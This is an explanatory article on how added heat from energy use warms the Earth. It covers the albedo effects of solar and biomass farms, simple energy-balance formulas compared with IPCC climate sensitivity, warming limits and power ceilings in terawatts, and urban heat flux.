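Other renewable sources can add heat if they darken the land. Hydropower reservoirs, with an albedo of about 0.08, are usually darker than the land they flood. Forests planted for fuel on bright dry land are a more extreme case. Stern and colleagues give an albedo of 0.12 for dryland forest and 0.28 for the open land around it, so under 240 W/m² of sunlight the trees would absorb an extra 38 W/m². They would take up at most 0.28 kilograms of carbon per square metre a year, which is less than 0.4 W/m² of fuel if wood holds 40 MJ per kilogram of carbon. The plantation would therefore add about 100 W of heat for every watt of fuel it grew. Wood from existing forest doesn't add heat this way as long as the forest grows back.

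### Why a common formula makes solar look better

Balbi and Lingam reach a more favourable result for solar power. For a planet with albedo A and panels with albedo Aₛ, they find that the added heat Q is:

Q = P × (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

The numerator is the extra share of sunlight that the panels absorb, and the denominator is the total share. With the Earth's albedo of 0.3 and perfectly black panels, Q is 0.3 × P. The heat from fossil and nuclear energy is assumed to equal P, so solar power appears to add less than a third as much heat for the same P.

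However, P in this formula is all the sunlight that the panels absorb, not the electricity they produce. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that their result is a lower bound because it leaves out the panels' limited efficiency. A black panel that is 20% efficient has to absorb 5 W of sunlight to supply 1 W of electricity, so it adds (a₁ − a₂)/ε = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 W of heat. A nuclear power station adds 3 W for the same electricity, which is only twice as much as the panel. A fusion plant that is 50% efficient adds 2 W, about 1.3 times as much as the panel.

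Their albedo of 0.3, by contrast, overstates the heat that solar farms add in most places outside deserts. Much of the Earth's albedo comes from clouds, which a solar farm does not remove. The grassland in the table has an albedo of 0.18 to 0.20, and the lake only 0.10.

### What measurements show

Estimates of how much solar farms darken the ground differ by more than a factor of ten. Stern and colleagues measured a drop in reflectance of 0.21. *A mosaic of microclimates* reports a drop from 0.31 to 0.20 in the Arizona desert, and another field study found a drop of 0.14 in China's Gobi Desert. *Satellite-observed changes of surface spectral reflectances due to solar farming* (Fan and Huang, 2020) found a smaller relative drop, of 20% to 25%, at one solar farm in the southwestern United States.

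*A global assessment of the effects of solar farms on albedo* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to compare 116 solar farms, each larger than 4 square kilometres, with the land surrounding them. It compared the two years before construction with the two years after, so that changes in the weather would cancel out. Albedo fell by an average of only 0.016. The average drop was 0.025 on barren land, 0.014 on grassland and 0.010 on cropland. The largest drop was 0.088, on barren land in Arabia.

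If albedo drops by 0.025, the desert farm with 22% efficient panels would add about 0.24 W of heat per watt of electricity instead of 2.0 W. But the satellite's albedo data have a resolution of 500 m, so they probably blend the panels with roads, gaps and unbuilt land. Electricity output per square metre would also be lower over that larger area, so the two kinds of measurement contradict each other less than they seem to. A reasonable range for modern desert farms is a few tenths of a watt to 2 W of heat per watt of electricity.

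Temperature measurements are a poor guide to added heat. Xu and colleagues found that the surface of solar farms was 0.49 °C cooler by day and 0.21 °C cooler at night than it would have been without them. pv magazine's *Study finds PV plants reshape land surface conditions* reports on a review of 147 studies covering 609 installations. The review found that the surface was 0.90 °C cooler by day and the air was 0.34 °C warmer, though the change in air temperature was not statistically significant. It also found a 17.5% drop in albedo, which means that the farms absorb more sunlight than the land did before, so their cooler surface does not show that they cool the Earth.

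Some of the energy leaves the farm as electricity, and the panels warm the air from both front and back. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating the impacts of utility-scale photovoltaic installations*, built a regional weather model that tracks all the energy entering and leaving the panels and the ground. They simulated the summers of 2018 to 2024 in north-western China with and without solar farms. In the simulations, the farms cooled the surface by 0.9 °C during the day but warmed the air just above it by 1.8 °C. Stern and colleagues also measured about 160 W/m² more heat passing into the air at midday in summer, although the surface was no hotter than the desert nearby.

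In this century, solar power affects the climate far more by avoiding carbon emissions than by absorbing sunlight. Stern and colleagues calculate that their desert farm needed about 2.5 years to make up for its lower albedo, if its electricity replaced the world's average mix of fossil fuels. The German and Panamanian farms needed less than a year. Added heat matters more than avoided carbon only when solar power is compared with another source that emits no carbon, such as fusion.

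### Very large solar and wind farms

Solar farms covering a large part of a desert could also change winds and rainfall. In *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*, Lu and Smith describe simulations with a model that links the air, oceans, land and vegetation. In the simulations, covering 20% of the Sahara with panels warmed the desert by 1.5 °C and the world by 0.16 °C, while covering 50% warmed them by 2.5 °C and 0.39 °C. The tropical rain belt moved north, so the Sahara gained rain and the Amazon lost about as much.

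Solar panels covering a fifth of the Sahara, about 1.8 million square kilometres, would supply about 70 TW, between three and four times what people use now. This assumes 260 W/m² of sunlight, with 15% of it turned into electricity, which is Lu and Smith's figure.

The simulated warming probably leaves out part of the heat. Chen and colleagues explain that earlier studies of the Sahara, including this one, represented panels by an "effective albedo", the panel's own albedo plus the share of sunlight it turns into electricity. Such a model treats the electricity as if the panels had reflected it into space, but the 70 TW would become heat wherever people used it, adding 0.14 W/m² averaged over the globe. Chen and colleagues object instead that the results depend heavily on the assumed efficiency and that the method ignores how panels exchange heat with the ground and air.

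The same shortcut may explain a surprising result in *Simulating Climate Responses to Large-Scale Photovoltaic Deployment with PlaSim* (Samanta and Rehfeld, 2026). The study varied the share of the world's land under panels in a simplified global climate model, with three grid sizes and three ways of representing the ocean. Panels with a low effective efficiency warmed the surface, while highly efficient ones cooled it. Greater efficiency can cool the place where the panels stand, but it cannot by itself cool the whole planet, because the electricity becomes heat elsewhere.

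Wind farms add no heat directly, but very large ones might add some by changing the vegetation. University of Maryland's *Large-Scale Wind and Solar Farms in the Sahara Would Increase Rain* (2018) describes a simulation in which wind and solar farms more than doubled the Sahara's rainfall. The Sahel, the dry region to the south, received an extra 200 to 500 mm a year. Turbines slow the wind near the ground, which makes air converge and rise, and dark solar panels make air rise by heating it. The extra rain allows more plants to grow, and because plants are darker than sand, the desert absorbs more sunlight. In the wind-farm simulations, this vegetation feedback produced about 80% of the extra rain.

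Wind farms on a realistic scale have much smaller effects. *20% of US electricity from wind will have limited impacts* describes simulations of the eastern United States on a grid of 4 km squares. In squares with turbines, summer rainfall rose by less than 28 mm, against a seasonal average of 428 to 450 mm, and winter and spring showed no such effect. The Sahara model used squares hundreds of kilometres wide and represented turbines only as rougher ground. The two studies also differ greatly in farm size and climate, so the American result does not rule out large changes in the Sahara.

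### How much power sun and wind could supply

Hein and Rudelle put the limit for renewable energy at 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours a year, or 23 to 114 TW. The low end is slightly more than present energy use, and the high end is almost six times present use. They took the range from a 2015 study by Deng and colleagues, which estimated how much land could be available for solar, wind and hydropower, and included a smaller contribution from biomass. The limit within this range depends mainly on how much land people prefer to keep for other purposes.

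Murphy's estimate of 7,000 TW is about 60 times the top of that range because he covers all land with solar panels. He starts with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, takes the 70% that the planet absorbs and the 28% of the globe that he counts as land, and assumes panels that are 20% efficient:

173,000 TW × 0.70 × 0.28 × 0.20 ≈ 6,800 TW

He offers this as an extreme case and asks where people would then grow food. The figure is still too high for panels on the ground, because the 70% includes sunlight that the atmosphere absorbs, and only a little over half of the incoming sunlight reaches the surface. Correcting for this gives about 5,200 TW. Solar farms also need gaps between their panels to avoid shading, so a farm with modern panels turns only about 10% of the sunlight on its land into electricity. This halves the total to about 2,600 TW.

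At the desert solar farm's output of 14 W/m², the lower estimates would require about 1.6 million square kilometres for 23 TW (1% of the world's land) and about 8 million for 114 TW (nearly the area of the Sahara). Wind turbines leave most of the land between them free for farming, but the atmosphere turns only about 1,000 TW of the Sun's heat into wind, much of it far above the ground. Murphy puts geothermal and tidal power at only a few terawatts each.

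Very large solar farms might also reduce one another's output. According to *Large-scale photovoltaic solar farms in the Sahara affect solar power generation potential*, they would change cloud cover around the world and leave less sunlight for panels in North Africa, southern Europe, India and several other regions.

Solar power on the largest scale would also have a heat problem. If desert farms supplied all 114 TW and added 2 W of heat for each watt they produced, the added heat would be 228 TW, or 0.45 W/m² over the globe. Hein and Rudelle count none of this heat. Covering all land with panels would produce 2,600 TW and, at the grassland average of 0.8 W of heat per watt, add about 4 W/m², which is more than the 3.10 W/m² by which human activity now alters the planet's energy balance. Floating panels would add much less heat and need no land, but storms, salt and distance would make them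 expensive on the open sea.

A civilisation that needed more power than its land could supply would have to use other sources. Hein and Rudelle consider nuclear fission, fusion and solar power satellites, and regard fusion and the satellites as practically unlimited if they can be made to work. All three would add their full output to the Earth as heat.

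## From added heat to warming, and the ceiling in terawatts

If the limit is 6 °C of warming, the Earth can take about 4,000 TW of added heat, or 200 times what people use now. A limit of 1 °C allows about 670 TW and a limit of 12 °C about 8,000 TW. These ceilings assume that each watt per square metre of added heat eventually warms the Earth by 0.76 °C, as the same amount of greenhouse heating would. Most published estimates give ceilings two to three times higher, because their formulas leave out most climate feedbacks and so give about 0.3 °C instead.

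### From terawatts to watts per square metre

The Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, so 510 TW of added heat comes to a heat flux of 1 W/m². For present energy use:

Q = P/(4πR²) = 20 TW / 510 million km² = 0.039 W/m²

P is the power, R is the Earth's radius and Q is the heat flux averaged over the globe. The result is a slight overestimate of the added heat, because some of the 20 TW comes from wind, water and sunlight.

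Climate scientists measure forcing in the same unit. Forcing is the change that a greenhouse gas or another cause makes to the planet's energy balance before the surface warms in response. Forster and colleagues put the forcing from carbon dioxide at 2.37 W/m² in 2025, compared with 1750. All the long-lived greenhouse gases contributed 3.58 W/m². Fine particles in the air offset 0.96 W/m² of this, and smaller effects such as ozone bring the human total to 3.10 W/m². Waste heat is 1.7% as large as the forcing from carbon dioxide alone.

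*The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) gives waste heat a larger share, 1/36, because it compares direct heat of 600 EJ a year with the Earth's energy imbalance, which is smaller than the forcing. It then attributes the other 35/36 of the imbalance to trapped sunlight, which overstates how much waste heat contributes to warming.

### The energy balance

At a steady temperature, the Earth loses as much energy as it gains. Balbi and Lingam write this balance as:

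S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

The first term is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, 240 W/m² averaged over the globe. S is the sunlight that arrives at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 W/m², and A is the albedo, 0.293.

The right-hand side is the infrared radiation that escapes to space. T is the surface temperature in kelvin. A black surface radiates σT⁴, where σ (sigma) is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m² per K⁴. The factor τ (tau) accounts for the greenhouse effect. A surface at 288 kelvin emits 390 W/m², but only 240 W/m² leaves the planet, so τ is about 0.6.

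Without added heat, the surface has a temperature T₀ at which S(1 − A)/4 = τσT₀⁴. Dividing the full balance by this one gives:

1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A)) = (T/T₀)⁴

Taking the fourth root and subtracting 1 gives the warming ΔT as a share of the original temperature:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1

The factor τ has cancelled out, so the greenhouse effect now enters only through T₀, which is 288 kelvin. When x is small, the fourth root of 1 + x is close to 1 + x/4, which leads to a simpler, linear form:

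ΔT ≈ T₀ × Q/(S(1 − A)) = 288 × Q/961 = 0.30 × Q

Present energy use therefore warms the Earth by about 0.30 × 0.039 = 0.012 °C. At 100 times present use, the linear form gives 1.18 °C and the full formula 1.17 °C. At 10,000 times present use, the linear form gives 118 °C and the full formula 79 °C, so the linear form is accurate only for modest warming.

T₀ has to be in kelvin. Entering the Earth's average temperature as 15 °C would make the calculated warming 19 times too small. The warming can be given in either unit, since a rise of 1 kelvin is a rise of 1 °C.

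### Three simple treatments

Murphy deals with the greenhouse effect differently. He calculates the temperature of an Earth that radiates straight to space, which is 255 kelvin, and then adds a fixed 33 °C:

T = ((S(1 − A) + p)/(4σ))^(1/4) + 33

Here p is human power divided by the area of the Earth's disc. The 33 °C stays the same however much heat people add, so only the 255 kelvin changes. The warming is 255/961, or 0.27 °C, for each W/m² of added heat averaged over the globe.

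Knox (1999), in *Physical aspects of the greenhouse effect and global warming*, treats the surface and the atmosphere as two layers with separate temperatures. Each layer reflects and absorbs a certain share of the sunlight, and the atmosphere also absorbs 89% of the infrared from below. He chose these values by trial and error until the model gave a surface at 288 kelvin, an atmosphere at about 245 kelvin and an albedo of 33%. Heat released at the surface then produces a warming of:

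ΔT = 114 K × ε

In this formula ε (epsilon) is the added heat divided by the average incoming sunlight, which Knox takes as 342 W/m². The warming is therefore 114/342 = 0.33 °C per W/m². This is a little higher than Balbi and Lingam's result, partly because the Earth in Knox's model reflects more sunlight. His model also distinguishes heat released at the surface from incoming sunlight that the atmosphere absorbs, which warms the surface less.

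Hein and Rudelle use Knox's constant of 114 K for their main results and also test three higher values, 122, 126 and 154 K. Knox got these when he tried to include the roughly 100 W/m² that the surface loses through evaporation and rising air, which his standard model omits. The version that produced 154 K had an average surface temperature of 269 K, about 4 degrees below freezing, so it is a poor model of the Earth.

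The close agreement among the three treatments is weak evidence that they are right, because all of them apply the Stefan–Boltzmann law to an Earth whose albedo and atmosphere stay the same as it warms. Balbi and Lingam also checked their formula against a climate model's results for the United States and western Europe, and obtained 0.36 °C where the model gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. This is also a weak test, because the formula describes the whole globe and winds carry heat out of any one region.

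### The factor of four in Murphy's formula

For the year 2000, Murphy divides 14 TW by the area of the Earth's disc and gets a p of about 0.1 W/m². The real heat flux, averaged over the Earth's whole surface of 510 million km², was 0.027 W/m². His temperature formula is still correct, because it divides both the sunlight and the human power by 4.

Murphy mistakenly quotes 0.1 W/m² as the Earth's heat flux, and so finds the energy imbalance only ten times as large as waste heat. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) uses the same formula but correctly describes the 0.1 W/m² as four times the power per unit area of the Earth's surface.

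Using a number from one formula in the other makes the result wrong by a factor of four. Entering 0.1 W/m² as Q in Balbi and Lingam's formula gives a warming of 0.03 °C for the year 2000 instead of 0.008 °C. Entering the real flux of 0.027 W/m² as p in Murphy's formula gives a quarter of the correct warming. A quick way to check a published flux is to multiply it by the Earth's surface area. For 0.1 W/m² this gives 51 TW, far more than people used in 2000.

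### What climate feedbacks change

As the Earth warms, its atmosphere and surface change in ways that affect how much it warms further:

- Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas.
- In the tropics especially, the air high up warms more than the surface. This helps the planet radiate heat and offsets part of the water vapour effect.
- Snow and ice melt and expose darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight.
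- Clouds change in height, extent and brightness. On balance this probably adds to the warming, but it is the least certain of the four.

The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, adds these and some smaller feedbacks to the Planck response, the extra infrared a warmer planet emits if nothing else changes. The simple formulas include little more than the Planck response.

Scientists usually express the combined effect as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC gives a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. According to *Climate Sensitivity and Feedbacks*, an online reference page, the IPCC's latest assessment put the forcing from a doubling at 3.93 W/m². Dividing one by the other gives the warming per unit of forcing:

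3 °C / 3.93 W/m² = 0.76 °C per W/m²

The likely range becomes 0.64 to 1.02 °C per W/m² and the very likely range 0.51 to 1.27 °C. Even Knox's highest variant, at 0.45 °C, is below both ranges.

The warming of recent decades also points to a value well above 0.3. Dividing the 1.37 °C of human-induced warming by the forcing of 3.10 W/m² gives 0.44 °C per W/m² so far. The Earth has not finished responding, since Forster and colleagues find that its energy imbalance averaged 1.12 W/m² between 2013 and 2025. The warming to date has therefore offset only about 2 W/m² of the forcing, or 0.69 °C per W/m². The forcing is uncertain, but even at the top of its range, 3.83 W/m², the same calculation gives 0.51 °C per W/m².

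| Treatment | What it assumes | Warming per W/m² | Warming from 20 TW | Power that causes 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | Greenhouse effect adds a fixed 33 °C | 0.27 °C | 0.010 °C | 11,900 TW |
| Balbi and Lingam | Fixed share of infrared escapes | 0.30 °C | 0.012 °C | 10,500 TW |
| Knox, standard model | Two layers with fixed properties | 0.33 °C | 0.013 °C | 9,200 TW |
| Knox, highest variant | As above, with evaporation and rising air | 0.45 °C | 0.018 °C | 6,800 TW |
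| IPCC climate sensitivity | All the main feedbacks | 0.76 °C | 0.030 °C | 4,000 TW |

The true sensitivity may be above 3 °C. *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity* (Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi, 2026) used observations to narrow down how clouds, both high and low, respond to warming. If the sensitivity were 4 °C, only 3,000 TW would be needed to cause 6 °C of warming.

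### Does heat at the surface act like greenhouse forcing?

Using 0.76 °C for waste heat assumes that the climate responds to it as it does to carbon dioxide, which is reasonable for the global average. If people release an extra 1 W/m², the planet warms until it radiates an extra 1 W/m² to space, and water vapour, ice and clouds respond to the warming whatever its cause. The IPCC's *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* likewise separates the forcing, which disturbs the climate, from the feedbacks, which determine its response.

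Calculating the warming from the surface energy budget alone gives much too low a figure, even though people release the heat at the surface. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, warns against calculating climate sensitivity this way. A surface at 288 kelvin emits 390 W/m², and to emit 1 W/m² more it has to warm by 288/(4 × 390) = 0.18 °C. But the extra infrared warms the air, which then sends more infrared back down, so the surface has to warm further. In Knox's simplest model, where the atmosphere absorbs all the infrared from the surface, each extra watt that people release makes the surface emit two extra watts, because the atmosphere returns one of them.

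Waste heat might leave the surface mostly in rising warm air, which would reduce the surface warming but not eliminate it. Knox considers the extreme case in which all of the heat leaves this way. The atmosphere still has to radiate the heat away, and about half of that radiation goes downwards. In his equations the surface warming is half as large as usual, or 57 K × ε instead of 114 K × ε. The real reduction is probably smaller, because mixing within the lower atmosphere ties the temperature of the air to that of the surface, which a model with two independent layers can't represent.

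Abbot and Malani treat waste heat like extra sunlight, which works because their calculation allows for albedo. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight but none of the heat that people release on the ground, so 1 W of waste heat warms the Earth about as much as 1.4 W of extra sunlight at the top of the atmosphere.

A better reason for doubt is that people release most of their heat on land in the northern hemisphere, while carbon dioxide acts over the whole globe. The strength of the feedbacks depends on where the warming occurs, for example on whether there is snow to melt or low cloud to disperse. So 0.76 °C could be somewhat too high or too low for waste heat, in addition to the uncertainty in climate sensitivity.

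The oceans also delay the warming. *Climate Sensitivity and Feedbacks* puts the time to reach full equilibrium at 1,000 to 3,000 years, although much of the warming arrives within decades. A ceiling calculated from the energy balance is the power a civilisation could maintain indefinitely. A civilisation whose energy use was growing quickly would pass that ceiling before the temperature reached the limit, and the Earth would keep warming even if the growth then stopped.

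### How much warming is too much

Published estimates use limits from 1 °C of warming to the boiling point of water, each for a different reason.

Von Hoerner set the limit at **1 °C** of warming, as did Rose, whose earlier calculation Knox set out to test. Rose's "absolute upper limit" was added heat equal to 1% of average sunlight, which he took to cause about 1 °C of warming. He argued that experts might disagree about whether 1 °C would do major harm, and he regarded much larger rises as disastrous. This cautious limit is meant to keep the climate roughly as it was. Greenhouse gases have already caused more warming than that, and civilisation has continued to grow.

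The **6 °C** limit is based on the collapse of ecosystems. Balbi and Lingam cite simulations by Strona and Bradshaw (2018) in which species depended on one another for food and other needs, so one extinction led to others. According to the simulations, rapid warming of about 6 °C could be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that about 90% of species might die out at 6 °C. Balbi and Lingam add that at least two of the great past extinctions came with temperature changes of around 10 °C.

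At **7 °C** of global warming, heat stress would begin to make some regions hardly habitable. Heat stress depends on the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth and exposed to moving air. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, sweating can no longer cool the body enough, and people overheat even if they rest in the shade. Sherwood and Huber (2010) estimated that some places would start to exceed this limit at 7 °C of warming. Hein and Rudelle use 7 °C as the point where damage would stop the world economy from growing, and they also test 10 °C in case technology helps people cope. They based the judgement about growth partly on a survey of climate damage studies, but acknowledge that economists poorly understand the effects of such extreme warming.

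**12 °C.** Sherwood and Huber also estimated that warming of 12 °C would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Mullan and Haqq-Misra used this figure in their update of von Hoerner's work. People could survive for longer in air-conditioned buildings, but their crops and livestock would mostly remain outdoors.

**Warming of 42 °C** would bring the average surface temperature to 330 kelvin (57 °C), at which Balbi and Lingam expect a moist greenhouse. Normally most water vapour freezes out of the air before it rises very high. In a moist greenhouse much more of it reaches the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space. The threshold is uncertain by about 10 °C, and Hein and Rudelle put it at 340 kelvin. The oceans would take many millions of years to disappear this way, and the heat would kill people long before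 that, so the limit matters for whether a planet stays habitable at all.

Enough heating would cause a runaway greenhouse, in which the air contains so much water vapour that the infrared leaving the planet stops increasing as the surface warms. The Earth then can't restore its energy balance until the oceans have evaporated. Abbot and Malani report that the extra sunlight required to start a runaway greenhouse ranges from 10% to more than 21% across climate models, probably because the models simulate clouds differently.

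Murphy uses the boiling point of water, 373 kelvin, as the temperature limit, and so do Nachtrieb and Smith. Reaching it would take 85 °C of warming. This limit is a vivid illustration, but nobody could live on a planet that hot.

### The ceiling in terawatts

To find the ceiling without feedbacks, the energy balance can be solved for the heat flux:

Q = S(1 − A)/4 × ((1 + ΔT/T₀)⁴ − 1)

For a warming limit of 6 °C, (1 + 6/288)⁴ − 1 is 0.086. Multiplying by the 122,000 TW of sunlight that the Earth absorbs gives 10,500 TW. With feedbacks, the flux is 6/0.763 = 7.9 W/m², or 4,000 TW at 510 TW per W/m².

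The table does the same for each limit. It includes only warming from added heat, compares each ceiling with present use of 20 TW, and gives ranges that correspond to the IPCC's likely range of climate sensitivity. The runaway figures are 10% and 21% of absorbed sunlight.

| Limit | Reason | Ceiling without feedbacks | Ceiling with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | Climate stays roughly as it was | 1,700 TW (85 times present use) | 670 TW (33 times); range 500 to 800 TW |
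| 6 °C | Ecosystems collapse | 10,500 TW (520 times) | 4,000 TW (200 times); range 3,000 to 4,800 TW |
| 7 °C | Deadly heat in some regions | 12,300 TW (620 times) | 4,700 TW (230 times); range 3,500 to 5,600 TW |
| 12 °C | Deadly heat in large parts of the world | 21,600 TW (1,080 times) | 8,000 TW (400 times); range 6,000 to 9,600 TW |
| 42 °C | Moist greenhouse | 88,000 TW (4,400 times) | No higher than the runaway ceiling |
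| Runaway greenhouse | Oceans evaporate | Does not occur | 12,000 to 26,000 TW (610 to 1,280 times) |
| 85 °C | Water boils | 221,000 TW (11,000 times) | No higher than the runaway ceiling |

The value of 0.76 °C per W/m² can't hold for very large warming. It would put the ceiling for 42 °C at 28,000 TW, but climate models would already simulate a runaway greenhouse by then. Feedbacks must therefore become stronger before that point, and the true ceiling for 12 °C may be lower than the table shows. The values for 6 and 7 °C are more reliable, though they too lie beyond the few degrees of warming for which scientists have good evidence.

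The simple formulas do worse. A formula without feedbacks gives 7 °C of warming for 12,300 TW, but in the most sensitive climate model about the same power would start to evaporate the oceans. The ceilings for boiling are the least realistic. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 221,000 TW and Murphy's gives 264,000 TW, both roughly 10 to 20 times the power that would start a runaway greenhouse. Nachtrieb and Smith's balance assumes that the surface radiates directly to space, which gives a starting temperature of 255 kelvin instead of 288 and a ceiling of about 430,000 TW.

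One published ceiling is far too low. Balbi and Lingam calculate how much power a civilisation could use before its planet lost its liquid water. They put the limit at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the logarithm of their power use. That is 320 to 1,000 TW, which by their own formula would warm the Earth by only 0.2 to 0.6 °C. The calculation depends on the difference in sunlight between the inner and outer edges of the zone where a planet can have liquid water. That difference is about 0.7 to 1.5 times the sunlight the Earth receives, and they would get their result if they had treated those numbers as watts per square metre.

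For most purposes, the most useful limit is 6 °C of warming, with feedbacks included, because a civilisation that still depends on living ecosystems could hardly exceed it. A more cautious limit would also be reasonable, since warming of 6 °C would be catastrophic.

### Carbon dioxide uses up the same degrees

The ceilings in the table apply if the whole temperature limit is available for added heat. If the limit covers total warming since pre-industrial times, the 1.37 °C already caused by greenhouse gases counts against it. A limit of 1 °C then leaves no room for added heat. A limit of 6 °C leaves 4.63 °C, which lowers the ceiling with feedbacks from 4,000 to 3,100 TW.

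Hein and Rudelle start from a total of 7 °C of warming and assume that greenhouse gases take up 2 °C of it if countries cut emissions successfully and 5 °C if they don't. With Knox's constant, the 5 °C left in the first case allows about 7,600 TW of added heat, and the 2 °C left in the second allows about 3,100 TW. With feedbacks, these limits fall to 3,300 and 1,300 TW. Past carbon emissions could therefore reduce the heat ceiling by more than half, and the reduction could last at least 1,000 years, because Hein and Rudelle treat greenhouse warming as irreversible for that long unless people remove the gases from the air.

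Burning fossil fuels uses up the limit through both the heat of combustion and the warming from carbon dioxide, but the heat of combustion is by far the smaller part. Zhang and Caldeira (2015), in *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing*, compared the heat from burning a fuel with the energy trapped by the carbon dioxide it releases. The trapped energy exceeded the heat of combustion within two months. Over its whole time in the atmosphere, the carbon dioxide traps more than 100,000 times the heat of combustion.

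Carnegie Science's *Greenhouse gas-caused warming felt in just months* gives the results for each fuel. It compares the heat a power station is releasing with the heat that is being trapped by all the carbon dioxide the station has emitted so far.

| Fuel | Fuel burned once | Power station that runs continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 34 days | 95 days |
| Oil | 45 days | 124 days |
| Natural gas | 59 days | 161 days |

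Gas takes longest because it produces the least carbon dioxide for each unit of heat.

A rough check suggests that carbon dioxide from coal takes longer, about five months, to trap as much heat as the burning released. Carbon dioxide's forcing of 2.37 W/m² comes to 1,200 TW over the whole globe, and people have added about 1,150 billion tonnes of the gas to the air, so each kilogram traps about 1 W. An extra kilogram traps only about 0.8 W, because the effect weakens as the concentration rises. Burning coal releases about 10.6 MJ of heat per kilogram of carbon dioxide, and at 0.8 W, trapping that much takes 13 million seconds, both for a single lump and for a power station.

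It makes little difference in the long run whether the carbon dioxide takes one month or five to trap as much heat as burning the fuel released. If on average half of the carbon dioxide is still in the air over the first 100 years, it traps more than 100 times the heat of combustion in that time.

Fossil fuels couldn't sustain a civilisation at the heat ceiling for long. At 4,000 TW, people would use 126,000 EJ a year. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the world's remaining coal, oil and gas hold about 639,000 EJ, enough for about five years, even counting deposits that may never be worth extracting. By their estimate, uranium used in today's type of reactor would last about two weeks. The deuterium in the oceans would last about 125 million years, so if fusion works on that scale, a civilisation would reach the heat ceiling long before it ran out of fuel.

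## Heat concentrated in cities, regions and data centres

Waste heat has almost no effect on the Earth's average temperature today, but it already warms some places noticeably. Human energy use averages 0.039 W/m² over the globe, about 0.7 W/m² over western Europe, tens of W/m² in a large city and several hundred W/m² on the site of a very large data centre. The heat can warm the centre of Tokyo by as much as 1 °C in winter. Wind soon carries such heat away, so local warming limits how much energy people can use in one place rather than in the world as a whole.

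### Estimating local heat flux

The quickest way to estimate local waste heat is to multiply population density by average energy use per person. The United States uses 3.1 TW for about 340 million people, or 9,100 W each. At that rate, a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre would release 9 W/m², and a city district with 10,000 people per square kilometre 91 W/m².

This method works well for large regions but less well for cities. It assumes that everyone in a country uses the same amount of energy, which understates the heat of cities in poorer countries, where city dwellers use far more than the national average. It also assigns the waste heat from distant power stations to the people who use the electricity, and it misses the heat from airports, factories and data centres, where hardly anyone lives.

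A more detailed estimate adds up fuel sales, metered electricity and traffic counts. For one square kilometre of a busy city centre, it might look like this:

- **Traffic:** Vehicles drive 150,000 km a day and use 2 MJ per kilometre, which averages 3.5 MW.
- **Buildings:** Two million square metres of floor space use 200 kWh per square metre a year, or 46 MW.
- **People:** 20,000 people each give off about 100 W of body heat, or 2 MW.

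The total is about 51 MW, or 51 W/m². Buildings dominate, so the flux changes with office hours and the heating season.

The energy source matters much less for local heat flux than for added heat. Electricity from a wind farm adds almost no heat to the Earth, but it warms the city that uses it as much as the same amount of nuclear electricity does.

Published peaks in a city's heat output can be far above its average. *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming* (Zhang, Cai and Hu, 2013) cites 1,590 W/m² for the core of Tokyo in the early morning in winter. If all 627 square kilometres of Tokyo's central wards released heat at that rate, they would use 1 TW, nearly twice as much as all of Japan. Multiplying the wards' population density by Japan's energy use per person gives an average of about 67 W/m².

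### What climate models show

To find out whether concentrated heat changes the climate, researchers compare climate model runs with and without a map of human heat release. Flanner's *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009) provides such maps for the present and the future, including daily and seasonal cycles. Heat from non-renewable energy averaged 0.028 W/m² over the globe, 0.39 W/m² over the continental United States and 0.68 W/m² over western Europe. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* puts the regional heat at up to 40% of the local forcing from carbon dioxide. This heat causes much less than 40% as much warming as carbon dioxide, because wind spreads it over the rest of the world, while carbon dioxide acts everywhere.

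Flanner ran the model until the climate had adjusted to the heat. Neither the present heat nor the amount expected in 2040 warmed whole continents by more than the model's random variation. One scenario for 2100 did, with warming of 0.4 to 0.9 °C. Present heat had a significant effect only in grid squares where it exceeded 3 W/m².

Balbi and Lingam estimate the heat flux over the United States and western Europe in 2100 at about 1.2 W/m², three times the earlier American figure. The simulated warming there is 0.44 to 0.54 °C, or about 0.4 °C per W/m² of local heat. This is roughly half the 0.76 °C per W/m² expected when the whole globe receives the heat.

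Balbi and Lingam also write that climate models, including Flanner's, give a global temperature rise of up to about 1 °C in the next century if energy use keeps growing at its present rate. That figure is plausible for industrial regions but too high for the globe. A century of growth at 2.3% a year would bring energy use to 200 TW, which would warm the planet by about 0.3 °C.

Zhang and colleagues reported a much larger effect from present energy use. They selected the 86 squares of their model's grid where energy use in 2006 exceeded 0.4 W/m², all in North America, Europe and East Asia. These squares covered 1.3% of the Earth's surface and released 6.67 TW, or 42% of the world total. They added this heat to the lowest 130 m of the model's air. They simulated one century without the heat and five separate centuries with it, and left out the first five years of each run.

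With waste heat from cities included, winters were up to 1 °C warmer in Russia and northern Asia and up to 0.8 °C warmer on the Canadian Prairies, while western Europe became cooler. Some of the largest changes occurred far from the cities because the heat altered air pressure and the jet stream, so winds brought mild air to some regions and Arctic air to others. Warmer winters and springs largely offset cooler summers and autumns, and the global average temperature for the year changed by less than 0.01 °C.

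Zhang and colleagues say the heat they added averages 0.05 W/m² globally, but 6.67 TW spread over the Earth is only 0.013 W/m². The error doesn't affect the simulation, which used the heat in each square.

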